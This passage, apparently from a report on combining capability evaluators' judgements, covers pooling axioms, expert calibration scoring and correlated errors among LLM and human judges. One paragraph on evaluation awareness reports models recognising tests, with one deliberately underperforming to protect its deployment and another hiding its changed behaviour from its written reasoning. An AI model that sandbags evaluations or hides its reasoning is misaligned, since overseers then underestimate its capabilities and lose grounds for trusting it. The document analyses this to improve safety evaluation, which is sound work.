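The reason is that we also learn something about the evaluators from new evidence. Suppose the test in the example gives an alarming result with probability 0.8 if the model has crossed the threshold and 0.2 if it has not. The evaluator who reported 0.5 then expects an alarming result with probability 0.50, and the one who reported 0.1 expects it with probability 0.26. Updating their average after an alarming result gives the same figure as updating each report and then averaging with weights proportional to these probabilities, about 0.66 and 0.34. Updating the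 pool therefore shifts weight towards the evaluator who gave the result a higher probability, while a team that updates each report first and then applies the old weights misses this shift. Under a dictatorship, no weight can shift because one evaluator already has all of it.

Howard Raiffa worked out this reweighting in 1968, and Elkin and Pettigrew use it to defend the weighted average. They imagine two equally expert people at a horse race who disagree about whether a certain horse won the day before. A newspaper reports that it did. The person who expected this now has the better track record, so they think that person deserves more weight and that keeping the weights fixed is a mistake.

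Their argument fits well with the strict weighted averaging axiom. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi showed that a weighted average behaves as though exactly one evaluator were right, and evidence should change each evaluator's probability of being that one. Each evaluator's new weight is their old weight multiplied by the probability they gave to the result. This product does not depend on the other evaluators, so the axiom still holds after every update. But the team should reweight only on results that nobody had seen beforehand. Developers often run a test before outsiders do, so D could gain weight by predicting a result it already knew.

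The weights don't need to change if everyone gave the result the same probability beforehand. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Consensus in Motion* that a weighted average is then the same whether people update before or after pooling, even over several rounds of evidence. In their example, three people agree on the probability that population ageing is straining the health system (0.7) and that tax revenue is too low to cover the cost (0.6), but disagree about whether the country needs a new immigration policy. With either method, their average probability for the new policy rises from 0.57 to 0.67 when they learn that ageing is a strain, then to 0.75 when they learn that revenue is too low.

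Evaluators of dangerous capabilities will rarely be in this position. If two of them disagree about whether a model has crossed a single threshold, but agree about how likely a test result is if it has and if it hasn't, they must also disagree about how likely the result is overall. The only exception is a result that is equally likely either way, and so gives no evidence about the threshold.

The conflict between the axioms disappears on a single yes-or-no question. An evaluator's probability for "yes" is then their whole report, so event-wise independence rules out no pool, and the logarithmic pool satisfies all three axioms. Elkin and Pettigrew also consider pools that return a set of probabilities instead of one figure, and find that one such rule satisfies all their axioms. For the highest cell, however, D, E and G report probabilities ranging from 0.05 to 0.40, and a team would need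 a further rule to base a decision on that range.

### Evidence that only one evaluator has

External Bayesianity assumes that everyone receives the new evidence, while individualwise Bayesianity, which Dietrich and List introduced, covers evidence that only one evaluator receives. It requires the final pool to be the same whether that evaluator updates their report on the evidence before the reports are pooled, or shares the evidence afterwards and the group updates the pool on it.

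Dietrich and List prove that, if every report gives every cell a positive probability, only multiplicative pools satisfy this axiom. Such a pool multiplies the evaluators' probabilities for each cell, multiplies the result by a fixed correction and rescales. The proof treats each report as a piece of evidence. It starts with every evaluator giving all cells the same probability, then replaces these uniform reports with the real ones, one at a time. By the axiom, each replacement multiplies the pool by the new report.

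The correction prevents the team from counting shared background information more than once. If all n evaluators started from the same probabilities p(c), the correction divides by p(c) raised to the power n − 1. In the earlier case, two evaluators both started at 5% and moved to 34% after each saw a different alarm, so each has odds of 10/19. Multiplying these odds and dividing by the initial odds of 1/19 gives 100/19, or 84%, the correct probability. Without the correction, the result would be 22%, lower than either report, because the team would have counted the initial doubt twice.

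Chu and Shen (2026) tested this kind of correction on language models in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*. They gave three agents the result of one shared inspection of a machine, plus a private reading each from a sensor that was right 70% of the time. With two of the models they tested, the corrected product of the agents' reports matched the exact joint probability for all 32 combinations of readings.

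No pool for two or more evaluators can satisfy both external and individualwise Bayesianity. If everyone updates on the same result, external Bayesianity requires the pool to count it once, and individualwise Bayesianity once for each evaluator. A team therefore needs to know which evaluators have seen which evidence. If D and E share some evidence that G hasn't seen, neither the logarithmic nor the multiplicative pool is right, and Dietrich and List say the team needs a more complicated rule.

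### Thresholds with two conditions

Suppose a model crosses a threshold only if it has both the technical skill and the strategic judgement to replace a specialist. The evaluators vote on each condition.

| Evaluator | Skill | Judgement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | yes | no | no |
| E | no | yes | no |
| G | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

One majority finds the skill and another finds the judgement, but only G thinks the model has both. The team therefore reaches opposite verdicts depending on whether it votes on the conditions or the threshold. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, or the doctrinal paradox when the voters are judges. Replacing majority voting with another rule doesn't help much. Dietrich and List show in their 2017 work on general sets of questions that the conditions that lead to weighted averages for probabilities lead to dictatorship for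 yes-or-no judgements.

Averaging probabilities avoids the contradiction but can make two conditions appear related when neither evaluator believes they are. Suppose E gives the skill a probability of 0.9 and the judgement 0.1, and G gives the reverse. Both regard the conditions as independent, so each gives both occurring together a probability of 0.09. An equal average of their full reports keeps the 0.09 but gives each condition a probability of 0.5. If the conditions were independent, the probability of both would then be 0.25. The pooled report therefore implies that a model with the skill is unlikely to have the judgement (0.18). Elkin and Pettigrew cite a theorem that a weighted average of two reports preserves this kind of independence only if one evaluator has all the weight or the two agree on the probability of one of the conditions.

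The logarithmic pool preserves it here and gives 0.25, because the cells are exactly the four combinations of the two conditions. The pool can fail to preserve it when the cells are more finely divided.

The right figure depends on the evidence behind the reports. If E and G have read the same results in incompatible ways and one of them must be entirely right, 0.09 is correct, because both evaluators report it. But if both started at 0.1 for each condition, and E then found evidence only of the skill and G only of the judgement, as in the earlier example, together they should give each condition a probability of 0.9, and the probability of both is 0.81.

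In some cases the reports contain no useful information. Chu and Shen describe one agent who knows which connector a customer ordered and another who knows which arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, whichever type it sees. Together they know the answer, but no pool can recover it from two reports of 50%. The same can happen in capability evaluations. E may know which steps a novice cannot manage alone, while G knows which steps the model can supply, and the danger depends on whether these are the same steps.

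Chu and Shen tested a larger version of this problem, in which one agent knew a customer's requirements for connector type, capacity and temperature, and another knew the product's specifications. Multiplying the agents' probabilities, with a correction, gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When the agents passed on the specifications instead of probabilities, a language model that read them was right in all 60.

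### Pooling the conditions first

Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, propose pooling probabilities only for the basic questions, which they call premises, and deriving the rest from them. In the example, the team would average the probabilities for skill and for judgement, get 0.5 for each, and use these to calculate the probability of both. Event-wise independence then applies only to the premises. They argue mainly that people usually reach a view on a compound question through its parts, so a group should too. This also explains why a group might override agreement on a compound question, since E and G may have reached 0.09 for opposite reasons.

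If such a team follows E on skill and G on judgement because those are their specialities, the result can contradict something both evaluators consider certain. Suppose E and G are sure that the model has either both abilities or neither, and E gives "both" a probability of 0.2 while G gives it 0.8. The team then gets 0.2 for skill and 0.8 for judgement, but the two probabilities must be equal if the abilities always come together. Dietrich and List prove that a pool that preserves every shared certainty must use the same formula for all premises of this kind. With three or more logically independent conditions, that formula must be a weighted average.

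Nested thresholds leave the team more freedom. If the premises are "above the first threshold" and "above the second", the team could take the highest probability that anyone reports for each. For D, E and G these are 0.80 and 0.40, which gives (0.20, 0.40, 0.40) for the three cells. Unlike taking the highest figure in each cell, this needs no rescaling and never makes the model look safer than the weighted average does. It can still break sub-panel consistency, because a rule that is cautious about each threshold may not be cautious about the middle cell.

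The main drawback of premise-based pooling is that the team has to decide how the conditions are related. The figure of 0.25 is correct only if skill and judgement are independent. With a pooled probability of 0.5 for each, the probability of both could be anything from 0 to 0.5, and more capable models probably tend to be better at both. Dietrich and List suggest estimating the correlation from the evaluators' reports or from outside information, but in this example the evaluators report no correlation.

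The choice of premises also matters, and no formal test determines which questions are basic. Anthropic listed four weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. If a team treated the absence of each weakness as a separate condition, gave each a probability of 0.8 and assumed independence, the probability of crossing the threshold would be only 0.41. A developer could lower it further by adding a fifth condition. To prevent this, the team should fix the conditions before testing and also ask evaluators directly for the probability of crossing the whole threshold, then compare their answer with the calculated one. A large gap between the two would be a good reason to examine the evidence together.

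### When results arrive in stages

The table below applies to panels with at least two evaluators and three cells. A ranked pool is dictatorial on any panel with a single top-ranked evaluator.

| Pool | Unanimity | Event-wise independence | External Bayesianity | Individualwise Bayesianity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted linear | yes | yes | no | no |
| Logarithmic | yes | no | yes | no |
| Multiplicative | no | no | no | yes |
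| Ranked, one at the top | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ranked, several at the top | yes | yes | no | no |

For a team that receives results in stages, external Bayesianity is the most important of these. Without it, the pooled figure depends on the testing schedule, which the developer largely controls. Event-wise independence is easier to give up if the team fixes the cells in advance. Alternatively, the team can keep the weighted average and fix the order of pooling and updating, by collecting reports before the tests, pooling them once, and updating the pooled report after each result. The 0.55 in the example would then never arise, and nobody could gain by releasing a result early or late.

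This procedure requires the evaluators to agree on how strongly each possible result would count. External Bayesianity makes the same assumption. In Dietrich and List's account, people may start from different probabilities but must agree on what new information shows. Evaluators of AI models may well disagree about this, as they could over Anthropic's DNA screening test. They would probably find it easier to agree on the strength of each test before anyone has seen the outcome than afterwards, when everyone knows which interpretation favours the release.

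Private results are harder to handle because both the weighted average and the logarithmic pool give them too little weight. If only one of the two evaluators in the earlier example had seen the alarming result, the logarithmic pool would have multiplied the odds by two instead of four. The simplest remedy is to share the result with everyone before the next round of reports, though recipients can still use it incorrectly. In one of Chu and Shen's tests, a model given a complete table of 1,024 entries found the right one in only 22 of 25 cases, and needed a higher reasoning limit to find all 25.

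Ranked pools handle shared results well if one evaluator is alone at the top. If that evaluator is G, the pool is G's report, so pooling and updating in either order gives the same result. Elkin and Pettigrew accept a dictator in a similar case, where the head of an intelligence service has read every officer's report. But a private result of D's, however alarming, does not change the pool until G learns of it. If E and G share the top rank, the order matters again. A shared result that multiplied the odds of the highest cell by four would give 0.63 if the team pooled first and 0.61 if E and G updated first.

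A team that uses ranks also needs a rule for the days between a new result and G's revised report. If the team keeps G's old report, the pool doesn't reflect the new result. If it treats G as absent, the pool switches to D and E, who may be far less worried. The team would do better to update G's old report itself, using the agreed strength of the test, and rely on that version until G submits a new one.

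## Measuring evaluators' accuracy and shared errors

The axioms don't determine how large each weight should be. To base the weights on evidence, a safety team needs questions that its evaluators answered before the true answers were known. It could then record each evaluator's error on each question and give more weight to evaluators with smaller errors. The same record would show whether evaluators share errors. If D and E tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, E's agreement with D adds little evidence.

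Evaluators have almost no record of accuracy on capability thresholds, because nobody has been able to check past reports on thresholds such as CB-2. A short record would not help much either. If two evaluators answer the same 15 questions and their errors have a sample correlation of 0.4, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.1 to 0.8.

Engineers and public health agencies have the same difficulty. Colson and Cooke (2017) point out in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that analysts turn to experts because they can rarely observe the quantity they want to know. The usual remedy is to test the experts on other questions from the same field.

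### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known version of this test in the late 1980s, and analysts have since used it for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes its steps. The analyst first collects seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn.

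For each question, an evaluator gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. An evaluator asked what percentage of novices will complete a laboratory task with a model's help might answer 2, 10 and 30. This evaluator sees a 5% chance that the true figure is below 2, an even chance that it is below 10 and a 5% chance that it is above 30. The three numbers create four intervals, and over many questions the true answers should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

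The calibration score measures how well an expert's record fits those proportions. Let s₁ to s₄ be the shares of the M true answers that fell into each interval, and p₁ to p₄ the expected shares. The analyst calculates

2M Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the record departs from it. For a well-calibrated expert and a large M, this quantity follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance.

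An expert could earn a good calibration score by always giving very wide ranges, so the method also has an information score, which compares the expert's distribution with one spread evenly over the whole plausible range. The score for each question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of the range that interval i covers. The analyst averages these scores over all the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, percentile values of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while the narrower 5, 15 and 25 score about 1.2.

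Finally, the analyst multiplies the two scores. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get a weight of zero, and the others get weights in proportion to their products. The result is a weighted linear pool. Here is an invented example with ten seed questions and a cutoff of 0.05:

| Evaluator | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
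| D | 0, 2, 4, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| E | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 1.2 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| G | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

D gave the narrowest ranges, but four of the ten true answers were above D's 95th percentile. Even without the cutoff, D would get only about 1% of the weight, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores.

Small differences in calibration mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same answers to ten questions, except that four of one expert's medians were exactly right. The expert with the exact medians scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because the method counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the interval below it. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions, instead of the eight to ten that Cooke originally suggested.

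The method also does not fully satisfy the strict weighted averaging axiom. The plausible range normally depends on the lowest and highest estimates given, so a new evaluator with an extreme estimate can change the relative weights of the others, which Theorem 1 rules out. Analysts also often choose the cutoff that gives the whole pool the best score, which depends on who is in the pool. A safety team could fix the range and the cutoff in advance and then freeze the weights. It would still need a rule for panels on which only zero-weight evaluators report, and such a rule in effect puts those evaluators in a lower rank.

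### Performance weights and equal weights

To avoid testing the weights on the same questions that produced them, Colson and Cooke used 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen with a probability of 0.001 if the two methods were equally good. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that performance weights scored higher in 42 of 49 studies, which covered 530 experts and 580 seed questions.

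However, both comparisons used the product of calibration and information, which performance weighting is designed to reward. On calibration alone, equal weights did better in the larger set of studies, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weighting. Performance weighting scored higher on the product because its distributions were narrower. Cooke and colleagues consider this a good trade-off, and it probably is for many engineering problems. A safety team has more reason to hesitate over it, because the team's decision may depend on a small probability in the highest cell, which a pool that is too narrow would understate.

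Earlier tests, which removed one seed question at a time and used the others to predict it, gave mixed results. In the first, performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. A later team found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none across 40. Colson and Cooke regard these tests as biased, because an expert who did badly on the removed question gains weight in the pool that predicts it.

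There is better evidence that some experts are more reliable than others. For each study, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members 1,000 times. If differences between experts were just luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. But the real panel's average calibration score was above the median of the shuffled panels in 42 of 49 studies. They estimate that luck alone might explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

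Even so, the exact weights can be very unstable. In one study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the weights of seven experts each ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on which 13 questions were used to set them. With a similar number of questions, a safety team could reasonably use the scores to identify clearly miscalibrated evaluators, and weight the rest equally. It might find many miscalibrated evaluators, since about three quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05.

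### Seed questions for dangerous capabilities

According to Hanea and Nane, the best seed questions ask experts to predict results in the same field as the real question. Past results from a neighbouring field are a last resort. The team could base seed questions on expert exercises and automated tests if it collected predictions before the results were published. For example, it could have asked E and G how highly graders would rate the plans from the crop-disease exercise for Mythos 5.1. But D often runs such tests itself, so it already knows the results. To score D fairly, an independent body would have to run the tests and withhold the results until everyone had answered.

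Methods for continuous quantities are hard to apply to counts. For example, an evaluator who expects the model to succeed on one of ten pathogens can set the 5th percentile no lower than zero.

A trial of whether AI helps people in a real laboratory provides better questions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but not language models, while the 77 in the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Nobody taught either group the techniques. Only four people (5.2%) with access to the models completed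 the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

METR (2026) reported that this surprised many experts. In a companion study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, specialists and people with strong forecasting records had predicted success rates of 27% with the models and 12% without. If a safety team had collected its evaluators' percentiles at the same time, it could now score them against the trial's results. The trial could supply ten seed questions, one for each combination of task and group, although they would provide less information than ten independent questions because the same participants and laboratory produced all the answers.

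The seed question should be about the result Hong and colleagues observed, which is known exactly, because the underlying effect of AI remains uncertain. The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasts implied a ratio of 2.25, within that interval. So the forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but the trial does not show that they were wrong about how much the models would help. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

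Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that access to the models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with access also got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. These results are fairly good evidence against a very large benefit for novices using the models of mid-2025.

The trial cannot settle whether a newer model has crossed CB-1. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project. They had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. More skilled users might have got more out of the same models, although heavier users did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. The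 study was also published half a year after its last session, and by then developers had released stronger models. Seed questions from such trials will usually test how well evaluators understood the previous generation of models.

Another problem is that the classical model scores percentiles, while evaluators on a capability panel report probabilities for cells. Cooke proposed a version for probabilities, but it needs many more seed questions and analysts have seldom used it. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that people who do well at one kind of question will do well at another. A team could avoid the mismatch by expressing its thresholds as numbers, such as a twofold and a tenfold increase in novices' success rate. It could then derive the probability of each cell from evaluators' percentiles for that increase. But CB-1 and CB-2 contain no such numbers, and numerical versions would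 be different, narrower thresholds.

### How many independent evaluators a panel is worth

Averaging several reports helps because one evaluator's error can cancel another's. If k evaluators have independent errors of the same size, averaging their reports divides the variance of the error by k. If their errors have an average correlation of r, the variance of the average is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k times that of a single evaluator. The effective number of evaluators is how many independent ones would achieve the same variance:

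k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If D, E and G have an average correlation r of 0.5, they are equivalent to 3/2 = 1.5 independent evaluators. Each additional evaluator with the same correlation helps less than the one before, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, so even a hundred would be equivalent to fewer than two independent evaluators.

The formula does not account for a bias that is the same on every question. If all three evaluators always reported a probability 0.10 too low, the correlation between their errors would not rise, but their average would still be 0.10 too low. Detecting this bias requires comparing their reports with known answers.

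*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine leading language models from seven families. The main tasks were in natural language inference and came from three datasets. In two of them, the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they had to choose the better explanation of an event. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset and took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the models had to choose the better of two responses.

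| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | about 94% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | about 92% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | about 96% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | about 99.5% |

On MNLI, the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have all been wrong on fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one disagreed.

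Using models from different companies barely helped. The average correlation between judges from different families was 0.389, compared with about 0.44 within a family, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. A panel with only the best judge from each family was equivalent to 1.93 independent judges, fewer than the full panel was. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Methods that weighted judges by estimated accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual and expected results, even when they used the correct answers to set the weights.

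Some of this correlation might reflect hard questions. Kohli controlled for this by grouping the items by how much the human annotators disagreed, but difficulty explained only 7% of the gap on MNLI, or 13.5% with finer groups. Some items may be hard for language models in ways that human disagreement does not reveal. The majority answer may also be questionable where the annotators were divided, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may have been reasonable. But even on the items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

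These tests measured language inference, not dangerous capabilities, so the correlation of 0.391 may not apply to a safety team's own AI judges. They do show that judges from different companies are not necessarily independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models on other tasks. On one benchmark, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so improving each judge may not make a panel more independent.

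### Shared errors in yes-or-no verdicts

For two evaluators who each give a verdict, the probability of a shared error has a simple formula. If they are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, both are wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose D and E each miss 20% of models that have crossed a threshold. The share missed by both is 4% if their errors are independent and 10.4% if the correlation is 0.4. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used this formula to study pairs of language models judging whether claims were true. With one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the proportion of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another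 method it rose slightly. Much of the overlap comes from p₁p₂, the product of the two error rates, so a more accurate second judge may help more than a merely different one.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They gave both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. A safety team could try this with AI judges by asking them in separate runs whether a transcript shows that the tested model has a capability and whether it shows that the model lacks it. Passing this check would not be very reassuring, though, because judges also pass if they consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

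A single correlation is also too simple if evaluators make different mistakes depending on the truth. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, allow for this with a model borrowed from the physics of magnets. Let Jⱼ be 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 otherwise. For each possible true answer, the probability of a pattern of votes is proportional to

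exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ),

where hⱼ is judge j's tendency to vote yes, Wⱼₖ is the tendency of judges j and k to do so together, and the second sum covers each pair once. If W is the same whether the true answer is yes or no, the best rule is a weighted vote. If it differs, the amount of agreement is evidence in itself.

In an extreme case, every judge votes yes half the time whatever the correct answer is, but the judges agree with each other much more often when the answer is yes. A single vote then carries no information, and a rule that assumes independence does no better with more votes. A rule that measures agreement becomes almost perfect as the panel grows. Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that their method did better than methods that assume independence when six language models judged relevance, toxicity and summaries. With six judges, however, the method has to estimate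 6 tendencies and 15 pairings for each of the two answers, or 42 numbers in all, and no safety team has enough known threshold crossings to do that.

### Dependence among human experts

Human evaluators may also share errors. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined 40 panels with 698 experts and 586 seed questions. For each answer, he recorded the percentile of the expert's distribution at which the truth fell. The average correlation between members of the same panel was 0.39, almost the same as Kohli's figure for language models, though the two measure different kinds of error. Ten experts with this correlation would carry roughly as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The correlation was weaker for whether the truth fell inside the expert's 90% range, so panel members tended to share errors in their best estimates more than errors in judging their uncertainty.

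Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, also found correlations between experts in an earlier collection of studies. Where experts were correlated, methods that accounted for the correlation gave better forecasts.

Kohli's human annotators looked more independent, with ten of them worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. But Kohli estimated this by drawing labels at random from the combined answers of all 100 annotators, which ignores any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. Specialists in one field are more likely to do so, since they have similar training and read the same papers.

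Agreement among experts is also a poor guide to accuracy. Cooke looked at how often panel members agreed on whether the truth would fall inside their 90% ranges. The experts who agreed most with the others tended to be better calibrated in well-calibrated panels but worse calibrated in badly calibrated ones. A safety team needs seed questions to tell which kind of panel it has.

### Why capability evaluators make the same mistakes

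Evaluators of one AI model often test the same snapshot, a version saved at a particular point in training. If the developer supplies a version that refuses many requests or is weaker than the one it later releases, every evaluator's results will be too low. Evaluators may also use the same published tests. Hong and colleagues suggest that strong scores on biology benchmarks may overstate how much a model helps in a physical laboratory, so evaluators who all rely on those benchmarks could all overestimate the danger.

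Weak elicitation is another common cause of shared errors. Evaluators learn from the same guides and may all omit the same technique, such as giving the model a specialised tool. In the laboratory trial, participants obtained useful instructions for growing cells but struggled to get correct genetic sequences from the models. A panel that relied on similar users would have underestimated any model that could produce those sequences with better prompting.

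An error in the developer's information can also spread to evaluators, as could have happened when METR relied largely on Anthropic's own data. Discussion can spread errors too. After the Forecasting Research Institute told its forecasters the results of the laboratory trial and showed them each other's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together. The added information may well have improved their estimates, but it also meant they were all relying on the same trial.

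A further cause is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of Meta's model Muse Spark by the research organisation Apollo. The model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and deliberately underperformed to protect its chances of deployment. It mentioned being tested more often than any model Apollo had seen before. The post also reports that a Claude Mythos model recognised tests and changed its behaviour without showing this in its written reasoning. Researchers discovered this only by examining its internal activity, so evaluators who read only the reasoning would all have missed it.

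The problem is probably not limited to one developer. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher describes a small training run from which the team had removed examples that mentioned being tested. The model still mentioned tests more often as training went on. The researcher expects the same result for anyone who trains modern models with reinforcement learning.

A model that recognises a dangerous-capability test could score higher or lower as a result. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models which detect a test may try harder to pass it, or comply more readily with harmful requests because nothing real seems to be at stake. Deliberate underperformance is the greater danger, because it could lead every evaluator to underestimate the model's capabilities.

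Most of these causes make evaluators more likely to share a false "not crossed" than a false "crossed" based on a demonstration. If evaluators all use the same weak prompts, a capable model will fail for all of them. A false demonstration usually results from a more specific mistake, such as a grading error, leaked answers or a user who supplied the crucial step. Other evaluators can look for that mistake by checking the transcript and repeating the task.

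Suppose each evaluator misses 30% of models that have crossed the threshold and raises a false alarm for 5% of those that have not. False alarms are independent, but misses have a correlation of 0.6. The table shows the factor by which each set of verdicts multiplies the odds that the model has crossed.

| Verdicts | If all errors are independent | If misses are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| One "not crossed" | 0.32 | 0.32 |
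| Two "not crossed" | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| One "crossed" | 14 | 14 |
| Two "crossed" | 196 | 246 |

When evaluators' misses are correlated, a second reassuring verdict adds little to the first, but a second alarm is still very strong evidence. It is even slightly stronger than if the misses were independent, because evaluators who miss dangerous models together also detect them together. A team that measured only one overall correlation might discount a second alarm as heavily as a second reassurance.

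This applies only if the alarms come from demonstrations of the capability. Alarms based on benchmark scores or general expectations can be as correlated as reassurances. Before the laboratory trial, its designers assumed that about 40% of participants with access to the models would complete the core tasks, and the outside forecasters predicted 27%, but only 5.2% did.

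## Which axioms fail when evaluators are correlated

Evaluators' errors can coincide because they have seen the same evidence or because they work in nearly the same way. Before discounting their agreement, a safety team needs to know how much of their evidence is separate. If each evaluator has separate evidence, the right answer can lie outside the range of all their reports, which the weighted averaging axioms don't allow. If one evaluator nearly duplicates another, a weighted average may still be right, but the weights have to depend on who else is on the panel, which the axioms also rule out.

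### Shared and separate evidence

Suppose the probability that a model has crossed a threshold was 0.20 before testing, or odds of 1 to 4. Each of three evaluators then sees a result that triples the odds, making them 3 to 4, so each reports 0.43. The right combined probability depends on how many different results they saw.

| What the three evaluators have seen | Right joint probability |
|---|---|
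| One result, seen by all of them | 0.43 |
| Two independent results, one of them seen by two evaluators | 0.69 |
| Three independent results | 0.87 |

Three independent results triple the odds three times, to 27 to 4. The weighted average and the logarithmic pool both give 0.43 in every row. The multiplicative pool, corrected for the shared starting probability, gives 0.87 in every row. No pool that uses only the reports and the starting probability can be right in all three rows.

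In the last row, unanimity fails because the right answer is twice what every evaluator reported. The averaging axiom fails too, because the right answer for all three evaluators is 0.87, which isn't between the right answer for two of them (0.69) and the third's report (0.43). The non-strict axiom fails as well, because the only extra values it allows are those two endpoints.

In many panels, the evaluators' evidence overlaps in more complicated ways. Suppose D has seen one result and E another, G has seen both, and each result again triples the odds. D and E report 0.43 and G reports 0.69. G has all the evidence, so 0.69 is right. With the usual weights of 1, 2 and 2, the weighted average is 0.53. The multiplicative pool gives 0.95, because it counts each result twice.

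Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, derives a correction for any pattern of overlap, provided everyone started from the same probabilities and the separate pieces of evidence are independent. Evaluators who share a result that others lack submit an extra report based only on what they share. Here D and G would report 0.43 for the first result, and E and G would report 0.43 for the second. These two reports combine to odds of 9 to 4 for the evidence G shares with D or E. D's and E's own reports also combine to 9 to 4. The team multiplies D and E's combined odds by G's odds of 9 to 4, then divides by the odds for the shared evidence, which leaves 9 to 4, or a probability of 0.69.

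This works, but ten evaluators form 1,013 groups of two or more, and any of those groups might have seen something that the others have not. It is usually easier for the evaluators to share what they know with each other before anyone reports, as Dietrich also suggests.

When two evaluators' evidence overlaps, the right combined estimate can even be lower or higher than a figure they both report. Suppose E and G are estimating how often a model completes a task. Each watches ten attempts, sees four succeed, and reports 0.40. If they watched different attempts, the combined record is 8 successes in 20, or 0.40. If they watched the same four successes but different failures, it is 4 in 16, or 0.25. If they watched the same failures but different successes, it is 8 in 14, or 0.57.

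*Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) derives the general limits on the combined estimate. If two evaluators with equally large records both report p, and their starting assumptions carry little weight, the combined estimate can be anywhere from p/(2 − p) to 2p/(1 + p). For a report of 0.05, the range is 0.026 to 0.095, or roughly half to double the reported value. The low end is realistic because evaluators are probably more likely to share recordings of striking successes than of failures.

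### A near-copy on the panel

Suppose E and G work independently and are equally accurate, and a second institute, H, repeats G's evaluation with the same tests, prompts and graders. H reports (0.22, 0.36, 0.42), close to G's (0.20, 0.40, 0.40).

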